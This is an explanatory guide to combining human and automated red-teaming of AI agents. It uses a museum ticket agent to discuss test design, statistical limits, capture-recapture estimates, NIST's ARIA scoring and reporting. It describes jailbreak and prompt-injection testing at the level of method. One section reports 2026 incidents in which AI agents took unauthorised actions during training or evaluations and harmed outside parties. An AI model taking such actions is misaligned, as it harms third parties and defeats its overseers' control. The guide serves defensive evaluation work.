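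The approval step needs a separate, realistic test, because a clerk who would probably read each of five requests in a quiet room may not read each of 200 in a day. Microsoft recommends drawing up the approval summary from the action the agent is about to take, rather than from the agent's description of it. Testers should check that the clerk's screen works this way.

Someone with authority to delay the release should make the final decision. According to The Vanguard USA, the October 2026 Key Practices recommend starting a deployment only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. The museum could easily follow that advice.

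### What sends the agent back to human testing

After release, most changes need only the automated tests. If the museum corrects its opening hours in the agent's instructions, software can rerun those tests overnight. People should test the agent again after three kinds of event.

Suppose the museum gives the agent a fifth tool, which changes a customer's email address. The tool may be safe by itself but could be dangerous when combined with refunds or booking details. The four original tools formed six pairs, and the fifth adds four more. Engineers can write automated tests for the combinations that worry them, but people should also explore the new pairs before release, because the engineers may have missed a dangerous one.

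When a safeguard changes, software should rerun the old attacks first, and if any attack succeeds, that is enough to stop the change. Passing these tests isn't enough to approve the change, because the attacks were aimed at the old safeguard and a real attacker would adapt to the new one. The same applies when the museum loosens a rule, such as by raising the approval limit from $50 to $200. Replacing the underlying model should also count as changing a safeguard, since the model's own resistance to attack is one.

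Microsoft added seven classes of failure to its list after a year of testing, and it recommends that red teams cover all of them. A person can sometimes dismiss a class quickly. For example, one involves images that mislead agents operating a computer screen, and the museum's agent doesn't use a screen. Another involves information that enters early in a long session and distorts later decisions, which could well affect the agent because an email exchange with a customer may last for weeks. People would need to find out how this problem appears in the museum's system before software could test for it regularly.

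A real incident should have the same effect as any of these events. The museum would also be wise to repeat the human exercise every year, since small changes can add up to a different system.

### The limits of human testers

Purpura and colleagues point out that human testing is expensive, which limits the number and diversity of test cases. Clarke reports that experts sometimes get as little as ten hours to explore an area of misuse. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to run external exercises like OpenAI's at scale.

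Suitable experts may also become harder to find. As models cover more advanced subjects, testers need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous. Better safeguards also increase the effort needed for each successful attack. Organisers should therefore save specialists for exploration and difficult judgements, and use software for repetitive work.

Red-teaming can also harm testers, who have to think like attackers and read what the target produces. Ahmad and colleagues warn of psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups, and recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini (2025) planned further protections for a live session of *DAMAGeR*, their tutorial on automatic and manual red-teaming. They would warn participants before showing harmful text, remind them that they could leave at any time, and alternate about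 15 minutes of attacking with 15 minutes of rest and discussion. This schedule is sensible for a short event, but it isn't evidence of what is safe for someone who does the work every day.

Protecting testers can conflict with finding the harms that most need a human tester. Members of a community that a system demeans may be best placed to notice the harm, but they are also the most likely to be hurt by it. Recruiting only unaffected people doesn't resolve this conflict. Testers from that community need to give informed consent and be free to refuse particular topics without losing pay.

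Automation reduces the total amount of harmful text that people read, but it can make harmful text a larger share of what they still read. A tester exploring a chatbot sees many ordinary replies between the bad ones, while a reviewer confirming the results of an automated search sees mostly the worst material. Organisers should therefore limit the hours people spend on grading as well as on attacking.

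### The limits of AI testers

Incidents in 2026 show why the Key Practices limit where AI systems may red-team. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluations, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. About half of the incidents affected outside parties, including the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government Medicare portal. A security company executive wrote the article, and their own estimate of more than 80 incidents is harder to check.

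Some of the effects took months to come to light. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there. An organiser therefore can't assume from a lack of complaints that a test stayed within bounds.

Not all of these agents were red-teaming, but the risk is probably no lower for agents that are. TechRadar reports that Anthropic mainly blamed its test setup and operational failures for its incidents. Other organisers, with less experience and fewer staff, can make the same kinds of mistake.

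The museum should therefore use AI attackers only on the isolated copy. It can plant decoys there that raise an alarm if an agent gets access it shouldn't have, a method that The Vanguard USA attributes to the Key Practices. It should keep its logs where the agent can't alter them. If the agent tries to reach a real mailbox and the network blocks it, the museum should stop the run even though the attempt failed. The agencies call this a "near-miss", which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Before restarting, staff should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls all work.

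Some checks are possible only in the live system, such as whether a reply reaches the right customer and whether a refund above $50 waits for the clerk. People should run these checks by hand, with test accounts that belong to the museum.

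## How should the results be weighed when they disagree?

A confirmed success proves that the target has a flaw, whether a person or a program found it. A failed search proves much less, because the flaw may be somewhere nobody looked. If the museum's attacker model runs all night without extracting a quiz answer and a twelve-year-old extracts one the next morning, the chatbot has a flaw, however many automated runs failed to find it.

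A reported attack counts only if it really succeeded. In one automated test in *Agentic Security* (2026), most of the jailbreaks the software reported were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. A confirmed attack proves the flaw even if it works in just one of 50 repeats, and the repeats show how often an attacker could exploit it.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) shows that an AI attacker's failure is weak evidence that a system is secure. In 400 runs, AI models attacked a computer system that the researchers knew was vulnerable. The most reliable model, Gemini Flash-Lite, fully succeeded in 85% of its runs, so a single run had a 15% chance of falling short of full success. The chance that three independent runs would all fall short is 0.3%. But this model never reused login details from one part of the system in another, so it may miss attacks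 that depend on doing so, and more runs wouldn't necessarily find them.

### What a clean result rules out

If independent attempts each have a 0.3% chance of success, the chance that 1,000 in a row fail is about 5%. After 1,000 clean attempts, the museum could therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.3%. For *n* clean attempts, this upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ *n*, which gives 5% for 60 attempts and 0.1% for 3,000.

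The clean run doesn't rule out that an attacker making the same number of attempts would probably get an answer. At a success rate of 0.3%, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Attempts are also rarely independent. If the 1,000 prompts are rewordings of ten ideas, and all rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the museum has in effect made ten attempts, and the limit rises to 26%. If the museum spreads 1,000 independent attempts evenly over 20 quiz questions, each question gets 50, and the limit for each question is about 6%. A judge that misses 10% of real successes matters less here, because it raises the overall limit only from 0.3% to 0.33%.

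Most importantly, the limit applies only to the kind of attack in the sample. A thousand prompts in English provide almost no evidence about prompts in Zulu. For the same reason, the museum can't add 60 clean human attempts to 1,000 clean automated ones and claim a limit based on 1,060. It should give a separate limit for each kind of attack and list the kinds it didn't try.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

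NIST faced a similar problem in the pilot of its ARIA programme, where it combined the results of three kinds of test into one score. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, NIST AI 700-2, November 2025) describes the pilot. Five organisations submitted seven applications for one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. The tasks stood in for more serious risks. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information that an application should withhold.

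Each application went through three kinds of test:

- **Model testing:** an engineer ran a fixed list of prompts, such as three for television and eight for meals.
- **Red-teaming:** people tried to make the application break its rules.
- **Field testing:** people used the application as ordinary users might.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST combined the results in a "measurement tree", in which the individual answers and labels are the leaves and each higher point summarises the points below it. In the pilot, 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers filled in questionnaires, and experts labelled the conversations. NIST converted everything to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier.

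The tree mostly takes averages, but it uses the median for field testers' own answers. At the top, it takes the highest of the three test scores. NIST (2025) gives example results for three applications. The last two columns of the table below show what other rules would have produced.

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Highest (NIST's rule) | Plain average | Average with red-teaming counted twice |
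|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (trips) | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 | 2.21 |
| B (television) | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 | 3.42 |
| C (meals) | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 | 3.97 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because each one did a different task. The disagreements within each row are more useful. A developer who had run only the scripted prompts on application A would have thought it almost free of problems, but it scored four times as high in the red-teamers' sessions.

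Application C had the opposite result. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: the field testers may have missed problems that the experts noticed, the model may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. They also note that the highest scores came from small samples. The overall score of 6.30 is therefore a good reason to investigate the application, though it is a poor estimate of its risk.

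If red-teamers make an application fail and field testers notice nothing wrong, both results may be correct. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), an overview of ARIA, points out that red-teaming can't directly show whether a failure occurs in regular use.

The pilot is only a partial model for a combined exercise because people did all of its red-teaming. Its scripted prompts amounted to a small benchmark. A combined exercise would have to add an attacker model, either as a fourth kind of test or in place of the scripted prompts.

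The scores also measure validity and reliability, roughly whether an application did its job properly, and security is only part of that. Application C's 6.30 came largely from poor scores for basic functionality (9.00) and response quality (7.00). For application B, field testing produced the highest score because users found the answers unhelpful and incomplete. The experts gave B's red-teaming sessions 5.40 for broken rules, but the tree averaged that figure with milder ones, such as 2.56 for response quality, to give a red-teaming score of 3.55. NIST's rule therefore uses the worst of three averages, which can be much lower than the worst finding.

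Even the human labels were uncertain. On the question about broken rules, the experts chose "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 cases (15%). NIST has yet to include this uncertainty in the scores, and it left the weighting of different indicators to future work. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, the programme isn't designed for oversight or certification, so scores such as 6.30 and 2.88 aren't failing or passing grades.

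### Rules for combining the results

Taking the highest score best reflects the asymmetry between success and failure, because a clean result from one method can't offset a bad result from another. But it tends to overstate the result when the scores are noisy. If an application's true score is 3 on all three tests, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three will average about 3.85.

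The rule also gives developers a reason to test less, since an extra test can raise the highest score but never lower it. A guideline that used the rule would have to fix the set of tests in advance and restrict the rule to findings of similar importance. If NIST had taken the highest score of any individual item in the tree, application A would have scored 7.41, mainly because its answers contained superfluous information.

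Averaging reduces the noise but can hide serious results among harmless ones. If human testers give the museum's ticket agent a risk score of 8 and nine automated tests each give it 0, the average is 0.8. An organisation could lower its score by adding easy tests. The conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparing two success rates should also apply to averaging them.

Organisers could instead weight the results by how common each kind of attack is in practice. Suppose 95% of the attacks on the museum's quiz come from children typing by hand, who succeed 2% of the time, and 5% come from programmers with an attacker model, who succeed 40% of the time. The weighted success rate is 3.9%, which is a fair estimate of how many attacks will work but a bad estimate of the damage, because a single programmer might publish every answer online. The weights also go out of date if attackers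 switch to whatever works best.

Weighting by severity accounts for how much damage each flaw could do, but someone has to decide how many small flaws equal a large one. If scores on a ten-point scale are simply added up, ten flaws scored 1 count as much as one scored 10. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by reporting how the flaws are distributed by severity. It gives separate figures for coverage, novelty and how reliably an attack works when repeated. A table of flaw counts at each severity level is less convenient than a single score, but it lets a manager see if there is even one flaw severe enough to stop the release.

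Experts can also weigh the results by judgment alone. The best evidence on how well this works comes from software inspection, in which several people read a document to find its defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites a study in which inspectors estimated what share of the defects they had found, with a median relative error of zero. Overestimates and underestimates were about equally common, but any single estimate could still have been far off. Briand and colleagues also caution that relying on such estimates alone makes a decision less transparent.

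Sometimes the results don't show which of two systems is riskier. Greenberg and colleagues define one measurement tree as no riskier than another only if its score is no higher at every point. Suppose an update to the museum's chatbot lowers its automated risk score from 2 to 1 but raises its human score from 3 to 4. The highest score has gone up and the average hasn't changed, but under this definition neither version is safer than the other. The museum would have to look at the individual findings.

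The most sensible rule for a release decision is probably to let any confirmed severe flaw block the release, whichever method found it. Averages are better for tracking a system over time, provided the tests and their weights stay the same.

### What the overlap suggests

When people and software search the same system separately, the overlap between their findings gives a clue to how much both have missed. Suppose people find 20 flaws in the ticket agent, software finds 50, and 10 of the flaws are on both lists. People found 10 of the software's 50, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all the flaws, the agent has 100. The two lists contain 60 different flaws, so about 40 are still unseen. In general:

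estimated total = (flaws people found × flaws software found) ÷ flaws both found

The formula comes from biology. Researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many in a second catch are marked. Software engineers adapted the method to inspections by treating each inspector as a separate catch.

This estimation method hasn't worked well with small teams. Briand and colleagues tested several versions on data from real inspections and found that they tended to underestimate the number of defects. With fewer than four inspectors, the estimates were rather inaccurate. A combined exercise that compares one human list with one automated list is equivalent to an inspection with two inspectors.

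The main problem is that the formula treats every flaw as equally easy to find. Suppose the ticket agent has 10 obvious flaws, which both methods find, and 400 subtle ones, of which people find 10 and software finds 40. By chance, about one of the subtle flaws would be found by both methods, so the overlap would be 11. The formula would estimate 91 flaws in total, when the agent has 410.

Differences between people and software have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent has 70 flaws, 20 that depend on context and 50 that require persistence. People find 16 of the context flaws and software finds 2. People find 4 of the persistence flaws and software finds 48. The lists again contain 20 and 50 flaws, but they would share only about 5.4 on average, which gives an estimated total of about 184.

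In software inspection, the estimates usually seem to be too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software development doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions. In a combined exercise, the estimate could be too low or too high, since people and an attacker model probably differ more than two human inspectors do. If NIST is right that people and models are better at eliciting different harms, the estimate could easily be too high.

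The organisers' decisions also affect the overlap. If testers see the attacker model's near misses, they will find more of the same flaws, and the estimated total will be too low. The formula also requires both methods to search the same version. In the release plan above, people start exploring only after the museum has fixed the flaws that the software found. To use the formula, the museum would have to run the software again on the fixed version and keep the two sets of findings apart until both searches had ended.

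The estimate also depends on which findings reviewers judge to be the same flaw. Matching 12 flaws instead of 10 lowers the estimated total to 83, with 25 unseen, while matching only 8 raises it to 125, with 63 unseen. Even if every assumption held and every match were right, chance alone would give a 95% range of roughly 60 to 130 flaws for the original example.

More searchers would help, so the museum could count each tester and each independently built attacker model as a separate inspector. Repeated runs of one attacker model wouldn't add much because they share its blind spots. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies a similar method to ordinary software, treating each sample of crowd testers' reports as a new catch and using the overlaps to predict the total number of bugs.

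With four or more inspectors, an organiser can use an estimator that allows some flaws to be harder to find than others. Briand and colleagues recommend one called the jackknife, and most of the evaluations reviewed in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* favour it too. In its simplest form, with *k* inspectors, it adds (*k* − 1) ÷ *k* times the number of flaws that only one inspector found to the number found overall. If five inspectors find 24 flaws, and only one inspector found each of 10 of those, the estimated total is 24 + 0.8 × 10, or 32.

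It is less clear whether past experience can correct the estimates. Wohlin and colleagues improved theirs with a factor based on experience. Briand and colleagues tried to calibrate the models using errors from earlier inspections and found theoretical limits to this approach, which their data confirmed. Calibration would probably be harder for AI systems, because an attacker model's record against an older target may not apply to a newer one.

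When automated and manual red-teaming find few of the same flaws, an organiser has good reason to keep looking. Even a large overlap is only a weak reason to stop, because both methods may have found the same easy flaws.

### The margin of safety

In AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests leaving a "margin of safety" between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk the model may actually present. The margin can cover attackers' greater resources and what they learn after release. The Institute recommends a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. Disagreement between manual and automated results is a sign of uncertainty, so by that reasoning it also calls for a larger margin.

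The Institute doesn't say how large the margin should be or how to calculate it. One way is to apply it to the upper limit on the success rate. Suppose the museum can tolerate successful attacks on small refunds in 1% of attempts and wants a threefold margin. The upper limit must then be below 0.33%, which takes about 900 independent attempts with no successful attack. For access to customers' personal details, the museum might want a tenfold margin, which lowers the limit to 0.1% and takes about 3,000 such attempts.

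This kind of margin can't make up for attacks that nobody tried. If the tests left out an important kind of attack, the museum should try it, add another safeguard or release the agent to fewer people. The Institute lists adding safeguards, taking more time to get a reliable estimate and limiting the deployment further as options when the risk is too high.

### When people succeed and software doesn't

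Suppose the automated search finds nothing in the ticket agent and the human testers find five serious flaws. The museum should still fix all five, and it should trust the automated search less. If the five flaws were a fair test of the search, missing all of them would show, with 95% confidence, that it detects fewer than 45% of flaws like these.

The next step is to find out why the software missed the human testers' successful attacks. Staff can check whether the judge marks those attacks as successful, and then give the attacker model a larger budget. A faulty judge is the most worrying explanation because it may have missed other successes, so staff would need to score the saved conversations again. If the attacker model finds the attacks with a larger budget, the museum should keep using that budget. If the attacker model never tries the kind of attack that worked, people will have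 to keep testing for it until someone improves the software.

The discovery also weakens the evidence from clean automated results for parts of the agent that only software tested. If the booking tool is one of those parts, the museum should have people test it too, or allow a larger margin for error in its result.

### When software succeeds and people don't

Suppose three testers make 60 attempts in total without success, and the attacker model obtains one undeserved refund in 4,000 attempts. These results are compatible, because if the true success rate were one in 4,000, the testers would have had a 98.5% chance of finding nothing.

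Once staff have reproduced the refund on a fresh copy of the agent, it is worth taking seriously even if no customer would send 4,000 emails, because one person can run the search and others can copy the result. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore advises developers to consider what may become public about how to get around safeguards, and whether they could fix a disclosed flaw quickly.

The museum should also check whether the software had help that an outsider wouldn't have, such as a filter's confidence scores. The software may need that help only to develop an attack, so staff should send the finished attack through the channel that customers use.

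They should then repeat the attack, perhaps 100 times. If it works twice, copies of the attack are a modest threat, and a low limit on automatic refunds may be enough until the museum fixes the flaw. If it works 60 times, the museum should plan for a success rate of about 60%, because anyone who copies the attack can expect that rate.

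## What should the record of a combined exercise contain?

A reader can't make sense of conflicting results from people and software without knowing which version of the system each attacked, how many attempts each made and who decided what counted as a success. NIST's draft on misuse and two lists by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University cover most of this for a human team but less of it for software. None of the three includes an entry for how the two sets of findings relate.

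### The existing lists

The list in AI 800-1, described earlier, covers an exercise's goal, team and conditions. For the results, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks only for a "high-level summary". Developers should also make clear what the team didn't know about the design of the safeguards.

The Institute sets a higher standard for describing capability tests than for describing red-teaming. It wants enough detail for someone else to reproduce a capability test, including the prompts, the model's settings and any models that graded the answers. It may ask less of red teams because nobody can exactly repeat a week of improvised attacks. But anyone with the same software, settings and target can run an attacker model again, even if the results vary somewhat, so the record of the automated part of a combined exercise should meet the higher standard.

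Hoda Heidari's criteria from the 2024 workshop go further than the Institute's list by including the instructions, the permitted methods and any AI tools that support the team. Carnegie Mellon University reports that they also cover the target's conditions of release, the reasons for including or excluding team members, and whether others could reproduce the exercise. Afterwards, the organisers should say whether the exercise met the success criteria they set beforehand.

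*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) contains a longer question bank along the same lines. Its questions also cover what level of risk is acceptable, what blind spots the team may have, and how much time, computing power, money and expert help the exercise used. Someone must be in charge of the fixes. If the organisers withhold or delay any details, they should justify it.

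The question bank's automation questions cover which tools support the activity, why the organisers included them and how the team will use them. They suit a tester who works with a tool such as PyRIT, but fit poorly when an attacker model runs overnight on its own budget and may find flaws that no tester ever sees.

Developers weren't meeting even these expectations in the six industry exercises that Heidari's group studied. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were public for only three of them. Organisers usually disclosed what they had paid crowdworkers but not what they had paid teams of experts, so outsiders couldn't work out what the experts' findings had cost.

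### What carries over from automated benchmarks

NIST's draft AI 800-2 describes practices for testing AI agents and language models, including how to report results. These practices are a natural starting point for recording an attacker model, which is usually an agent too. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) recommends that NIST acknowledge readers without technical training, because evaluation results increasingly inform decisions such as insurance underwriting. A combined exercise may also have such readers, so its record should explain what each success rate counts.

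Other governments have published similar advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers evaluations that software grades automatically. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises the guidance in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, which says evaluators should record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, track versions of their code, and review detailed results for errors. Automated red-teaming normally has three models to record: the target, the attacker and the judge.

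*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), adds that evaluators should report the automated judge's version and prompt, or the rubric if people did the grading, and how far people audited the automated scores. They should also report confidence intervals and disclose their relationship with the developer. These recommendations apply equally well to red-teaming.

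### The missing fields

A combined exercise needs some entries that the lists either lack or mention only in general terms.

The record should include the attacker model's exact version, settings and instructions, and whether the developer trained the target to resist that attacker. A target trained on thousands of one attacker's attempts will probably resist that attacker better than it resists others.

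The record should state the **attempt budget and the stopping rule** alongside the judge's error rates. Suppose an attacker model may make 100 attempts at each test case but stops when the judge reports a success. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, about 63% of the cases that the attacker can't break will end in a false alarm. The attacker will stop early on those cases, so the total number of attempts will be much smaller than the budget allows.

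**The record should contain the full instructions given to both the human testers and the attacker model.** *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) finds that instructions for people typically state a goal, and that some also suggest topics and strategies or forbid certain actions. In one exercise, the organisers told testers to get the AI to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Testers with that goal will probably find more insults than privacy leaks. If an attacker model had a different goal, any difference in findings might have little to do with whether a person or software did the testing.

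**The record should show who found each flaw and whether the other side found it too.** Software can reproduce a tester's finding by rerunning the finished attack, which confirms that the attack works, or by finding the same flaw without help, which is evidence about coverage. Only independent finds are suitable for estimating how many flaws both sides missed, so the record must also show when each side saw the other's results.

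**Who confirmed the flaw.** A name or role is enough, along with whether that person knew which method had produced the attack.

The record should show how many attempts testers made in each area of risk and name the areas they didn't test. A list of goals doesn't reliably show what testers covered. Feffer and colleagues describe testers with limited time who kept probing one area of risk because harmful answers were easy to get there.

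The platform described in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* already stores much of this for each finding: the severity, a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the target complied, the prompt and response, the attack strategy, the scoring method and a link to the whole conversation. An organiser could use the same format for human findings and add who confirmed the flaw and whether the other side found it independently.

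### A specimen record

Suppose the museum tests its ticket agent before release. People and software attack the same version in the same week, and neither side sees the other's results until both have finished. As in the release plan above, the threat model is an outsider who emails the agent. All labour costs $60 an hour.

| Field | Human team | Attacker model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Ticket agent 1.3, isolated copy, all safeguards on | The same |
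| Dates | Monday to Friday | Tuesday night |
| Attacker | Two outside security testers, two ticket clerks, one customer | Attacker 2.1, default settings; its attacks played no part in building the agent |
| AI tools | None | Judge 1.4 |
| Instructions | Two goals, five sample topics, no contact with real customers | The same two goals; full text on file |
| Access | Customer email only | The same |
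| Attempt budget | 30 hours; 6 attempts on each of 40 test cases (240) | 100 attempts on each of the same 40 cases (4,000) |
| Stopping rule | Make all 6 attempts, even after a success | Make all 100 attempts, even after a success |
| First judgement | The tester | Judge 1.4, which caught 90 of 100 known successes and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 known failures |
| Suspected successes | 18 | 90 |
| Confirmed successes | 14 | 54 |
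| Cases broken | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Attackers' own reading | "The approval step is the weak point" | Engineer's note: "Most successes repeat one idea" |
| Cost of attacking | $1,800 | $1,120, including set-up |
| Cost of checking | $90 | $450 |

The confirmed successes come from five flaws. Two reviewers, who didn't know which side had produced each attack, ran one finished attack per flaw 20 times on a fresh copy.

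| Flaw | Severity | Cases broken by people | Cases broken by software | Found first by | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Second refund for one booking | High | 2 | 3 | Software | Reviewer 1 (17 of 20 runs) |
| B. Another customer's visit date revealed | High | 2 | 2 | People | Reviewer 2 (9 of 20) |
| C. Refund above $50 without the clerk's approval | High | 3 | 0 | People | Reviewer 1 (12 of 20) |
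| D. Written promise of a refund that the rules forbid | Low | 0 | 2 | Software | Reviewer 2 (15 of 20) |
| E. Refund paid to someone other than the buyer | High | 0 | 2 | Software | Reviewer 1 (2 of 20) |

Together, the two sides broke 12 of the 40 cases, counting once the four that both broke through flaws A and B. Nobody tested attachments, languages other than English, exchanges lasting more than a day, or an attacker with a staff password. The museum's head of ticketing is responsible for the fixes. Flaws A, B, C and E block the release.

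This record lets a reader check conclusions that a success rate alone would leave open. The software broke two more cases than the people did, but the 95% confidence intervals are about 12% to 38% for software and 9% to 32% for people, so the difference is no reason to think that software is the better attacker here. The judge catches about 90% of successes, so the 54 confirmed ones suggest a true total of about 60, with about six among the 3,910 replies that nobody checked.

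The zeros in the second table differ greatly in how much evidence they provide. Software failed to find flaw C in 300 attempts on the three cases that people broke, which is fairly good evidence that this attacker model has a blind spot. People failed to find flaw E, but they made only 12 attempts on the two relevant cases. Software succeeded in 4 of its 200 attempts on those cases, or 2%. At that rate, people would have had a 78% chance of finding nothing in 12 attempts, so their failure is almost no evidence about their ability.

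The "found first" entry can depend on when each method was run. The software found flaw A on Tuesday and testers found it on Thursday, but the testers would have received the credit if the software had run on Friday. The entry is useful for paying a bounty or seeing how long a flaw took to find, but the columns that show what each side broke are better for deciding which method to keep.

The costs are also easier to compare. Software found four flaws for $1,120, or $280 each, and people found three for $1,800, or $600 each. Including the cost of checking, each flaw cost about $393 for software and $630 for people. Checking adds more to the software's figure because reviewers had to check 90 suspected successes from the software and only 18 from people.

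### What can be published

A complete record would include working attacks, so the museum can't publish it in full on its website. In AI 800-1, the Safety Institute advises developers to publish as much about their evaluations as they can without endangering public safety, and as much about their safeguards as they can without making them ineffective. A developer might share sensitive details only with the appropriate national security authorities.

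ISED offers a more practical arrangement, with a different level of detail for each audience. The public gets enough to understand the results. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, may get more sensitive information under controls. The developer or owner of the system gets the detailed findings, including the vulnerabilities, so that it can fix them. For the museum, the split might look like this:

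| Reader | What the museum shares |
|---|---|
| The public | Dates, team, budgets, judge's error rates, cases broken, number of flaws at each severity, and whether the museum has fixed them |
| An outside auditor or government body | All of that, plus descriptions of the flaws, the instructions and the full list of what nobody tested |
| The agent's developer | The complete record, including every conversation |

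It is hardest to decide where to record the untested areas. Announcing that nobody tested attachments would give attackers a hint, but leaving this out would lead readers to think the exercise covered more than it did. ISED warns evaluators to consider what others could infer from the information they share. A serious attacker would try attachments anyway, so the museum could probably say publicly that it tested single-day exchanges in English without attachments, and keep the details for the auditor.

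A flaw can be unsafe to publish even after it has been fixed. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on well-defended models often worked on other models too, so an attack that no longer works on the museum's agent may still work on a theatre's. The museum should tell the developer of the underlying model first and give others time to respond.

If a developer withholds everything, outsiders also can't use the attacks to test their own models or check the developer's claims. In one of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, the organisers released all 38,961 attacks so that others could run such tests. A developer that calls its record too sensitive to publish may be sincere or may be hiding an embarrassing result, and outsiders can't tell which. Requiring a written justification helps a little, but it would be better if an auditor with the complete record publicly confirmed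 that the published figures match it.

However, published attacks soon lose their value as a test, because developers may train later models on them. ISED therefore suggests keeping part of any benchmark dataset private, possibly a large part, since developers can use the released part to generate similar training data. An organiser that publishes old attacks should hold some back for the same reason.

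A small organisation may not know of a trusted body to report to. Panellists at the Carnegie Mellon workshop noted that policy experts had suggested sending reports about AI to an organisation similar to the Computer Emergency Response Team, which handles reports of computer security problems. The museum could then send its findings to one place instead of finding every developer they might affect.

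### What system cards reported in 2026

A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and risks, usually published at release. The 2026 cards are the nearest public equivalent to the record above, and the best of them are quite detailed about automated attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote to break earlier models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training data. The results have 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI also used attackers that adapt over a conversation. It reports those results by attempt budget and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in the budget. OpenAI states clearly that these tests left out the additional safeguards that protect the released product.

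The results for prompt injection are harder to interpret. Resistance to indirect attacks, the kind behind agent hijacking, rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a big improvement, but if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Results for different numbers of attempts, like those given for jailbreaks, would be more useful here than an average.

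OpenAI gives much less detail about the human testing in the card's safety overview. It mentions internal and external jailbreak testing, and challenging requests that came partly from human red-teaming, but doesn't give the number of testers, their hours or their attempts. Readers of the overview therefore can't tell whether people found anything that GPT-Red had missed.

The summary of cyber safeguard tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and describes the safeguards as about as robust as those on Claude Fable 5.1. Grading by severity is sensible, but the summary doesn't give the attempt budget for this result or state whether people or software searched for jailbreaks. Its readers therefore can't tell how much confidence the result deserves.

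A record should state whether the testers were internal or external and which methods they used. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 refers to "internal and external red-teaming" of the cyber safeguards. That distinction is relevant to independence but doesn't show which method was used, since an outside firm can run an attacker model and a company's own staff can attack by hand.

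Bounty programmes also need their own entries in the record. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of an earlier OpenAI card, Mowshowitz quotes the company's announcement that selected researchers could submit universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many harmful requests. Researchers presumably submit only the attacks that work. OpenAI could therefore report how many jailbreaks they found and how serious these were, but it couldn't calculate an attack success rate without a count of failed attempts.

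OpenAI linked a finding to a method in its account of preparing Astra for release. It says that automated red-teaming found universal jailbreaks, and that it improved GPT-5.6's safeguards to cover them. If OpenAI reported the same for human testers, along with the effort behind each set of findings, outsiders could start to compare the two methods.

The museum should also copy the Astra card's practice of listing each later change with its date. OpenAI's list includes health results that it corrected after finding a mistake in its test setup. The museum may well find similar mistakes, such as a judge that ran with the wrong instructions. It should then correct the figures and keep the old ones on file, because someone may already have approved a release based on them.

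## Should a standards body prescribe the mix at all?

A standards body probably should not prescribe the mix as a ratio. No study has shown that a particular split between people and software works best, and the split depends on what you count. In the specimen record above, people made 240 of the 4,240 attempts, or 6%, but accounted for 62% of the spending on attacks. That exercise would fail a rule requiring people to make at least half the attempts, but pass one requiring at least half the spending to go to them.

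The arguments for prescribing something looser, such as a minimum amount of each method or a common way to measure the results, are better. NIST heard several of them in early 2024, after it asked the public how to carry out its tasks under President Biden's order. Feffer and colleagues analysed the replies. Most came from individuals and civil society groups, but many came from companies.

### The case for common methods

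Suppose two suppliers offer the museum a ticket agent. The first had three employees attack its agent for an afternoon, and they found no flaws. The second hired five outside testers, ran an attacker model for a week, and found and fixed 12 flaws. Both can truthfully claim to have red-teamed their product, and the first supplier's report looks better because it shows no flaws. If a guideline set a minimum for each method, the museum could at least see that the first supplier's test was too small.

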